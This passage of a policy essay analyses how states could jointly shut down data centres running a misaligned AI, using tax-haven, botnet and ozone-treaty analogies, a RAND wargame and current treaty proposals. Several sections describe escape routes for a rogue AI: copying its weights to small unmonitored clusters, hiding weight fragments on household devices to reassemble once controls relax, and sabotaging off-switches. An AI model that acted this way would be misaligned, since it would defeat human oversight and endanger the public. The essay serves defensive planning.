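The common standard covered far more havens, but it also made exchange automatic, so we can't credit joint coverage with all of the larger falls. The best evidence that coverage itself matters is Bénétrix and colleagues' finding that a new agreement has more effect when agreements already cover more of a country's offshore deposits.

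Some money still moved. When Bénétrix and colleagues allowed for this, they found that household deposits fell by about 14% in participating havens and rose by 7.6% in havens outside the system. These percentages apply to different totals, so they don't give a displacement rate. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that deposits in havens fell by about $45 billion while foreign deposits in the United States rose by about $55 billion. Dividing the rise by the fall gives 122%, but these are separate estimates, and nobody traced the money from the havens to the United States. As with Bitcoin mining, a rate above 100% probably includes growth with other causes.

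Other people moved their money into assets the standard didn't cover. Parrinello reports that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property. Where havens enforced the rules weakly, researchers found no response to the standard.

Even so, the standard achieved a lot in Denmark. In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) matched about 650,000 bank reports a year to tax records to estimate what happened to the wealth that Danes would otherwise have kept hidden abroad. Owners brought about 40% of it home and declared another 20% to the tax authority. A further 10% became visible to the authority but remained undeclared, and 30% stayed hidden.

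Joint coverage can change a host state's decision about AI by lowering the displacement rate. In the three-host model, no host closes alone at a rate of 70%, but each would below 60%. An agreement that covered only some of the likely havens might therefore be enough. It might also work better for computing as a whole than it did for deposits, because an owner can move money in a day but may need years to house and power many chips.

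Partial coverage would work much less well for a single AI model than for hidden wealth. Money that leaves Zurich for Hong Kong is no longer in Zurich, but a company or an AI can copy weights to Hong Kong and keep the original. Catching 70% of hidden wealth recovers roughly 70% of the lost tax, whereas closing 70% of the sites that run a misaligned AI may prevent almost none of the harm if the copies at the remaining sites can do the same damage. The AI equivalent of British property would be a small cluster that falls below an agreement's size limit.

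Which countries join matters even more for AI. The common standard largely succeeded without the United States, but an AI agreement without it would leave out 72% of the world's AI computing power.

### Striking on the same day: McColo and Emotet

Even when host states act jointly, workloads have time to move if the states shut down their facilities one after another. Two operations against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, give some idea of what acting on the same day might add.

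McColo was a Californian company that rented out servers, some of which criminals used to control botnets that sent junk email from computers around the world. On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off after seeing evidence of what it was hosting. No government ordered this. The disconnection took the controllers of six major botnets offline, according to *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, a post by security researcher Richard Clayton on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

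Spam fell immediately, though estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It thinks the low estimates probably came from counting only the messages left after filtering.

Spam volumes began to rise again after two weeks and were back to their old level after four months, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), which cites Google's figures for the second half of March. If spam would otherwise have stayed level, the displacement rate was 100% within four months, but some of the increase might have happened anyway.

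Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and grew into a service that spread other criminals' malicious software. In January 2021, police and judicial authorities from six European countries, the United States and Canada took control of its infrastructure in a coordinated action, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) reported that more than a million Windows computers were infected at the time.

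Emotet was spreading again by November 2021, about ten months after the operation. By March 2022 it had around 130,000 infected computers, far fewer than before.

Emotet's longer absence is consistent with simultaneous action working better, but two cases can't establish that. The outcomes are measured differently, by email volume for McColo and by the size of a single network for Emotet. The authorities acting against Emotet also seized its infrastructure, whereas McColo's suppliers only disconnected McColo. And Emotet's criminal customers could switch to a rival service during those ten months, so crime may have fallen less than infections did.

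A simultaneous closure removes the first-mover cost if every host takes part. It also gives the operator or the AI less time to prepare chips elsewhere. But every participating government needs the legal power to act at short notice and has to keep the date secret.

Botnets resemble AI more than bank deposits do because they are software, which people can copy. Neither operation removed everyone who could restart the activity. If a copy of the weights survived and its holder could find chips, closing AI facilities simultaneously would likewise give governments some months at most. They would have to use that time to look for the remaining copies.

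Closing a single AI facility would probably achieve less than closing McColo did. The hijacked computers depended on controllers at McColo, so one closure in California reduced spam worldwide, but copies of an AI that hold their own weights don't depend on a central site in this way. However, a large AI model needs specialised chips, while an ordinary home computer can send spam. If states closed all the big facilities together, the model might take longer to return to its old scale than spam did.

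### Conditions for joining, penalties and payments: the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are CFCs, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that gave them up alone would have borne the cost while factories elsewhere kept making them.

The Montreal Protocol has a minimum-participation clause. Under *Article 16*, as published on the United Nations Environment Programme's website, the treaty would start on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it by then and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controls. Otherwise, it would start 90 days after ratifications met those conditions. Because the shares were based on a past year, no country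 could change its own during the negotiations. The treaty took effect on time.

The three-host model shows why such a clause can change a decision. If C stays open, A gains 4 when both A and B close but 9 when B closes alone, and B likewise gains more if A closes alone. Now suppose A and B, which together hold 80% of the computing, consider a treaty that takes effect only when hosts with two-thirds of the computing have joined. If either stays out, the treaty never takes effect and the other doesn't close. A therefore chooses between 4 and nothing, and B between 12 and nothing, so both gain by joining.

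Under a clause based only on computing power, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold by itself, and no group of states could meet it without the United States. China, with about 10%, would be indispensable only if the threshold were above 90%. Negotiators could also require a minimum number of states, as the Montreal Protocol did, or name the states that have to join. A higher threshold protects members better against havens, but it lets more states block the treaty.

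The clause does nothing about a state that stays out after the treaty has started, so the Montreal Protocol also restricts trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them. The restrictions extended to some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid them by showing that it followed the rules anyway. Like a border charge on carbon, the restrictions made staying out less profitable, but they went further by closing the market altogether.

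Poorer countries had a different objection. They used only small amounts of the chemicals and didn't want to pay for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. The original treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members added a fund, paid for by richer countries, to cover the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every member of the United Nations has now joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the controlled substances.

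In the three-host model, a penalty and a payment can have the same effect. If A and B close, C gains 68 by closing too. Suppose it could instead earn a profit of 130 per unit on the 0.56 units of work that it receives from them:

0.56 × 130 = 73

C then stays open, because 73 is more than 68. A trade penalty costing C more than 5, or a payment of more than 5, would persuade it to close. A and B could easily afford the payment, since C's closure would spare each of them a harm of 76. But C knows this too and could demand much more, though a credible penalty would limit how much.

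Members of an AI agreement could penalise a haven by refusing to sell it chips, if the members included the countries that control the supply. A ban on using the haven's AI services would be harder to enforce than the ozone rules, because customs officers can inspect a tank of gas or a refrigerator, but an AI's answers arrive as data. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, some Italians probably got around the block.

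The Montreal Protocol also had help from chemical companies, which developed substitutes they could sell in place of CFCs, so a ban didn't mean going without refrigerators. An AI agreement might lack such help. A host state's closest equivalent would be to keep its facilities open for models it considers safe. It could do this if it acted against a single model instead of ordering a general closure.

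A bigger difference is that model weights can be copied. The damage from non-members' CFCs is roughly proportional to the amount they produce, so a treaty that covers 90% of production gets most of the benefit. But one set of weights can supply any number of sites. A haven that receives a single copy could pass it to others, and an export ban can't make the supply run out as it can with a chemical. Penalties on havens are therefore much better suited to limiting the growth of computing than to keeping a particular model out of a country.

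The treaty was also slow compared with an AI emergency, taking effect more than 15 months after governments adopted it in September 1987. A minimum-participation clause would help in an emergency only if states had already met its conditions and agreed what event would require them to close facilities.

### Knowing where the danger begins

Treaties need fewer penalties when each member can see that its own withdrawal would cause a disaster. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett argues that climate treaties can work this way if the threshold for catastrophic climate change is known and staying below it is well worth the cost. Countries are then in an assurance game, and the threat of catastrophe keeps them in the agreement.

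Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could put up to 20 tokens into a common pool, with the first ten costing 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every token in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15.

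In one version, everyone knew the threshold was 150 tokens, which the group just reaches if each player pays in 15. A player who then holds back one token saves €1 but causes a loss of €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat as long as the others pay.

In another version, players knew only that the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. One more token in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. For the player who pays for it, the token is worth:

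(1% × €15) + €0.05 = €0.20

Paying in a token costs a player €1 and is worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in total. A selfish player therefore keeps the token, even though the group would be better off if the player paid. The uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20, made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain. Players in such games also tend to pledge less than they propose for the group, and then pay less than they pledged. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold.

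People don't need perfect knowledge to cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted a dividing line, with success when the uncertainty is smaller and failure when it is larger, and their experiments strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs above, paying for the last token is worthwhile if:

(€15 ÷ width of the range) + €0.05 > €1

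A group can still cooperate when the range of possible thresholds is less than about 16 tokens wide. For example, a group that knew the threshold was between 145 and 155 could cooperate, but one that knew only that it was between 135 and 165 would probably fail.

The equivalent threshold for AI is the least computing a misaligned system needs to do serious harm. If governments knew that this was 80% of the present total, A and one partner in the three-host model would each know that its own closure was essential. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from zero to 100%, the expected harm would be proportional to the computing still running, and no host would gain by closing alone. Research that narrows the range could therefore encourage cooperation as much as a penalty would.

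The result about the size of the loss is encouraging, because governments may be able to work together without agreeing on how many billions an AI attack would cost. But every student knew that missing the threshold would be expensive. Some governments doubt there is any danger, and the experiments didn't test that kind of disagreement. They also used equal players with a few euros at stake, while host states differ enormously in size.

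If a single copy can do all the damage, governments know the threshold exactly, since they have to stop every copy, but they don't know how many copies there are. A state deciding whether to close its facilities can't tell whether it would be stopping the last copy or one of hundreds, so it faces much the same uncertainty as the students who failed. Records of file transfers could reduce that uncertainty by showing where the weights had gone. Hosts would have to preserve those records when they closed a site and let other states' inspectors check them, because a host that claimed to have the last copy would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

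## Emergency action and current proposals for AI agreements

Host states facing a misaligned AI might have only hours to act, whereas governments spent years negotiating the ozone treaty and the common standard on bank accounts. The fifth premise therefore holds only if states can carry out an agreement within hours, which none has ever had to try. The nearest evidence comes from role-play and studies of emergency planning.

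### Washington rehearses an AI attack

In spring 2025 RAND began running an exercise called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that 50 people played it in four separate groups. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them very senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. One group had only officials, and another had one official among twelve players.

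The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. At the start, a cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. There were reports of similar attacks around the world. Without knowing who was responsible, the players had to recommend a response and ways to prevent further attacks. A week later in the scenario, investigators had confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack, and the agents were spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

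What the players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks before it spreads | Essential partner |

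The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help in locking down networks. A simple calculation shows how much certainty cooperation might require. Suppose a joint closure is worth 80 to the United States if a rogue AI is responsible, as it was to host A in the three-host model. If China is responsible, working with it would cost the United States 200, because China would learn about American defences. With p as the probability that the attacker is a rogue AI, and China as the only other suspect, cooperation pays if:

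80p > 200(1 − p)

This requires p to be above 71%. If the two countries could cooperate without revealing much, so that the loss from a mistake was only 20, p would only need to be above 20%. A procedure that protects each side's secrets could therefore help as much as faster investigation.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. So a host might disconnect its own facilities before it had identified the attacker, even if it had to wait for evidence before asking a rival to do the same.

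Nobody played China, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would have answered a request for help. The script also identified the attacker after a week. Real investigators might need longer, and by then a copied model could be running almost anywhere.

### What to settle before an emergency

Players in all four groups wanted officials to set up and use a back channel to China on rogue AI before a crisis. The two governments have since made a start. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps in September towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline can carry a warning, but it doesn't commit anyone to act on the warning. It also has to work during the attack, when the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, according to one RAND group. Governments would therefore need a separate, secure line.

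A warning does little good if the recipient doesn't believe it. Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments had no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It recommends a shared definition and shared detection criteria. In the three-host model, host A joins a closure by the others only if it thinks the probability of real danger is above about 24%. States that had already agreed what evidence would count could reach that estimate sooner. Letting foreign experts check the evidence by visiting the machines would be safer than sending their government the AI to examine, which would create another copy of it.

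Someone also needs the authority to give the order. Gruetzemacher distinguishes two ways to organise this. Circuit-breakers act automatically and reset quickly, like the rules that halt share trading when prices plunge. They suit accidents, such as AI systems that trigger each other faster than people can follow. Against an AI that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, in which officials take increasingly drastic steps, each approved at a higher level, and keep each step in place until they have verified that it is safe to relax it.

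That is a sensible way to avoid overreacting, but it could be too slow for an AI that copies itself across borders. States could combine the two methods by agreeing to disconnect automatically for 24 hours while leaders decided whether to extend the disconnection. The cost would be modest. At $23 million per gigawatt, one idle day at all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list would waste about $470 million of equipment time, and interrupted services would add to that cost. Each state would still need a domestic law authorizing the disconnection. Britain's government has declined to create one, and American officials appear to lack one.

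Emergency shutdown plans also need rules for reopening data centres. Gruetzemacher describes how an AI might hide pieces of its weights on many household devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI once it finds reports that governments are relaxing their controls. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" until engineers have confirmed that the threat is gone.

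The hosts would also have to agree on a date for reopening, because the first to reopen would have no competitors. If all three hosts in the model had closed and C reopened alone while the AI was still present, C would suffer harm of 20 and regain business normally worth 8. C would therefore reopen only if scarcity made its computing more than two and a half times as valuable as usual, or if it had persuaded itself that the danger was over. A joint inspection before any host reopens would guard against both.

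### Five current proposals

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It has published its plan in a treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and a paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into facilities that a new international agency monitors.

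Jointly controlled computing would go further by having several states share control of the same facilities. Each state would have an off-switch or a vote on whether to use one.

Britain's Manchester Compact is much less specific. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham hopes to reach agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

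The other two plans come from the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. In November he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the overall pace of development. At the end of the month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that AI labs would agree on the limits and have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

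| Proposal | Who would be bound | What it would limit | Does it reach existing facilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | States that join | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | Yes, but existing models could keep running |
| Joint control | States that share the facilities | Any work in those facilities | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | Governments that endorse it | Risks from advanced AI, through checks and reporting | Only if "step in" comes to include shutdowns |
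| Amodei's law | Developers under US law | New training and self-improvement | For inspection, not closure |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Labs that agree | The capability of new systems | No |

### Who joins, who stays out and who pays

MIRI's treaty text sets no minimum number of members. According to the paper, the United States and China would probably start the treaty and other countries would follow. The paper estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years unless they enforced it worldwide.

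A closure of existing facilities might also need only two governments at first, and two can coordinate much faster than twenty. American orders could reach up to 82% of the world's AI computing if foreign host states didn't obstruct them, and China has another 10%. But the remaining 8% would be more than enough for a single dangerous model.

Under the treaty, members could normally buy AI chips with the agency's approval, but the agency would refuse sales to non-members by default. If a state inside or outside the treaty seemed to be building a superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its chips. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. These terms would deter havens much more strongly than the ozone treaty's trade restrictions, but they could also discourage states from joining.

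The G20 normally works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the Manchester Compact would probably have no formal threshold for taking effect and no penalties for staying out. Any large member could delay it. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The G20 also excludes possible havens such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Singapore. Britain is prioritising this agreement over a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

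Congress could pass Amodei's proposed law without waiting for other countries, and it would cover most of the leading developers because they are American. Amodei wants to work with China on safety but keep restricting its chip supply. Altman and Brockman's approach could start sooner, since companies can make promises without legislation. However, a company that refused would face no legal penalty unless governments added one.

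None of these arrangements would help a host state much with the cost of a closure. Members of MIRI's agency would fund its regular budget through contributions based on the United Nations scale. Those contributions would pay for inspectors but would not cover the $23 million a day that a campus loses while idle. Under the two company plans, developers would bear most of the cost of testing and delay. Joint control has an advantage because states that share a facility can agree in advance how to split the loss from shutting it.

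### Who could order a halt

MIRI's proposed agency could act quickly on some matters. Its director-general could tighten the limits on training immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The agency could also pause a monitored training run if the model showed worrying abilities. It would need a majority of the council to inspect a suspicious site, and the host would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. These searches would help stop people from removing chips, but they wouldn't stop someone from sending a trillion-parameter model out over a cable, which can take just 13 minutes.

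One clause would require an operator to power down a facility's existing chips if the agency decided that it couldn't verify what they were doing. Inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a joint closure, but the clause applies only when verification fails. If inspectors could verify that a facility was running a permitted model, and the model turned out to be misaligned, the agency would need some other basis for closing the site.

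A collective off-switch would deal with that case directly. Like any simultaneous closure, it would also remove the first-mover cost among its members. But it would be difficult to persuade states to accept a switch that others control.

The company plans would slow the arrival of new systems. Amodei proposes that the government be able to block dangerous training and that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Altman and Brockman's limits would hold back a new system until its developer had shown adequate safeguards. Either proposal might prevent an emergency, but a rule against training a successor would not shut down a misaligned model already running in several countries.

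Burnham's promise that people will be able to "step in" might eventually mean a shutdown power. For now, Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, which is a good reason to plan for failures as well as test for them.

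### Copies of the weights

MIRI's size limit works far better against training a dangerous model than against running a stolen one. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, the largest that could escape monitoring, can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. To reach the 10²⁴ limit it would need:

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or two years

Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. So a cluster that would take two years to train an illegal model could start running a copied one almost immediately. One per cent of the world's AI computing would be enough for more than 10,000 such clusters. The treaty would forbid owners to split up large clusters to avoid monitoring, but many small ones would be legal from the start.

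The paper accepts this limitation. It argues that governments need to stop before anyone trains a system that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, because controlling the use of such a system would require more invasive measures. MIRI's agreement is thus mainly a way to avoid ever needing a joint closure. If a dangerous model already exists, the size limit would have to be much lower, or inspectors would have to check which models people run on small clusters.

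Better records of where each model's weights are stored would help under any of the proposals. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside AI companies could keep these records, and Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. In an emergency, host states would then have a list of the official copies to disconnect. The list wouldn't include stolen copies or any that the AI had made secretly.

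### Cheating and distrust

A government might hide chips from inspectors, so MIRI proposes searching for existing chips as well as tracking new ones. The proposal relies on sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity use and whistleblowers, who would be entitled to asylum. Inspectors would at first stay at the monitored sites, because remote methods of checking chips aren't yet reliable. These measures could make it hard to hide a large training cluster, but not a small cluster running a copied model.

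Cheating also becomes easier as AI research advances. The paper cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take 10²² in a little over four years, which is few enough to train without approval. MIRI therefore wants to restrict research into more efficient methods, but many scientists would resist such limits.

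A government could also break the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. Since MIRI's proposal would leave most chips intact, that government could then restart dangerous work quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more warning, perhaps a decade, but everyone would lose the useful AI that runs on them. MIRI chose instead to rely on members to intervene in time. Keeping the chips is probably unavoidable for a temporary closure, since few hosts would agree to destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

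Even if the United States and China are both honest, MIRI expects each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Its treaty would therefore let both check independently, using satellites and other intelligence, and forbid either to interfere with the other's checks. The inspected state would have to approve the inspectors, but the agency would keep lists of approved people to avoid delays. Sharing chips might also help, and China would gain easier access to American chips by joining MIRI's treaty. Amodei would instead ask for China's cooperation while continuing to restrict its chip supply. That might still work on matters where China would give up little by cooperating, such as exchanging warnings.

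Many American opponents of restraint say that China would overtake a country that slowed down. As Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. This argument supports a delay of a few months better than it supports a general closure, which would leave China as the largest host.

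### False alarms and abuse of the off-switch

A shared power to shut down AI could cause enormous disruption by mistake, and the voting rule largely determines how often. Suppose five states share control. In any year each has a 2% chance of wrongly believing there is an emergency, and in a real one each has an 80% chance of recognising it in time. If they judge independently, the results are:

| Votes needed | Chance of a false shutdown in a year | Chance of stopping a real emergency |
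|---|---|---|
| One of five | 9.6% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 94% |
| All five | Almost zero | 33% |

Requiring three of the five votes looks like a good compromise, while requiring all five would make the switch nearly useless. The states would often rely on the same evidence, so a convincing fake could mislead several of them at once. Because voting also takes time, the agreement could let any member order a 24-hour stop but require three votes to extend it. If the yearly chance of a false alarm is 9.6% and each one costs $470 million in idle equipment, the average cost would be about $45 million a year. Interrupted services would add to that, and hospitals and emergency services would need exemptions or backups.

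Deliberate abuse is harder to prevent. A state that could stop everyone's AI for a day might threaten to do so in a trade dispute, much as China used its control over Nexperia's exports. Members could suspend the voting rights of a state that gave a false alarm without good evidence. Criminals or the AI itself might also attack the switch. Gruetzemacher recommends that facilities disconnect automatically if someone tampers with the mechanism. This stops an AI from disabling it but lets any successful saboteur cause a shutdown. Players in two of the RAND groups worried about security and civil rights when they discussed installing off-switches in many products. Limiting the switches to the biggest AI facilities would reduce both problems but would miss small clusters.

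Companies that control the pace of AI could abuse that position as well. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreement among leading labs could protect them from new competitors. Giving governments the final decision, as Amodei's law would partly do, answers some of this objection if officials have enough expertise to question what the companies tell them.

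MIRI's treaty carries the most serious risk of abuse because it allows attacks on other countries' facilities. A member could attack on evidence it considered credible, and the executive council would review the attack only afterwards. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, limit the damage and stop once the threat was over. Members would also promise not to retaliate against an action that followed the rules, which would protect a cautious state from the kind of pressure Canada and the Netherlands faced.

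In the treaty text, the council has 15 members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, who would have no veto. Eight votes could approve an inspection in the United States or China over that country's objection, and neither is likely to accept this. The paper instead proposes starting with only those two countries on the council, so that each could block the other's misuse of the agency. Until the council expanded, however, hosts such as Ireland and Malaysia would have no vote on orders affecting facilities in their territory.
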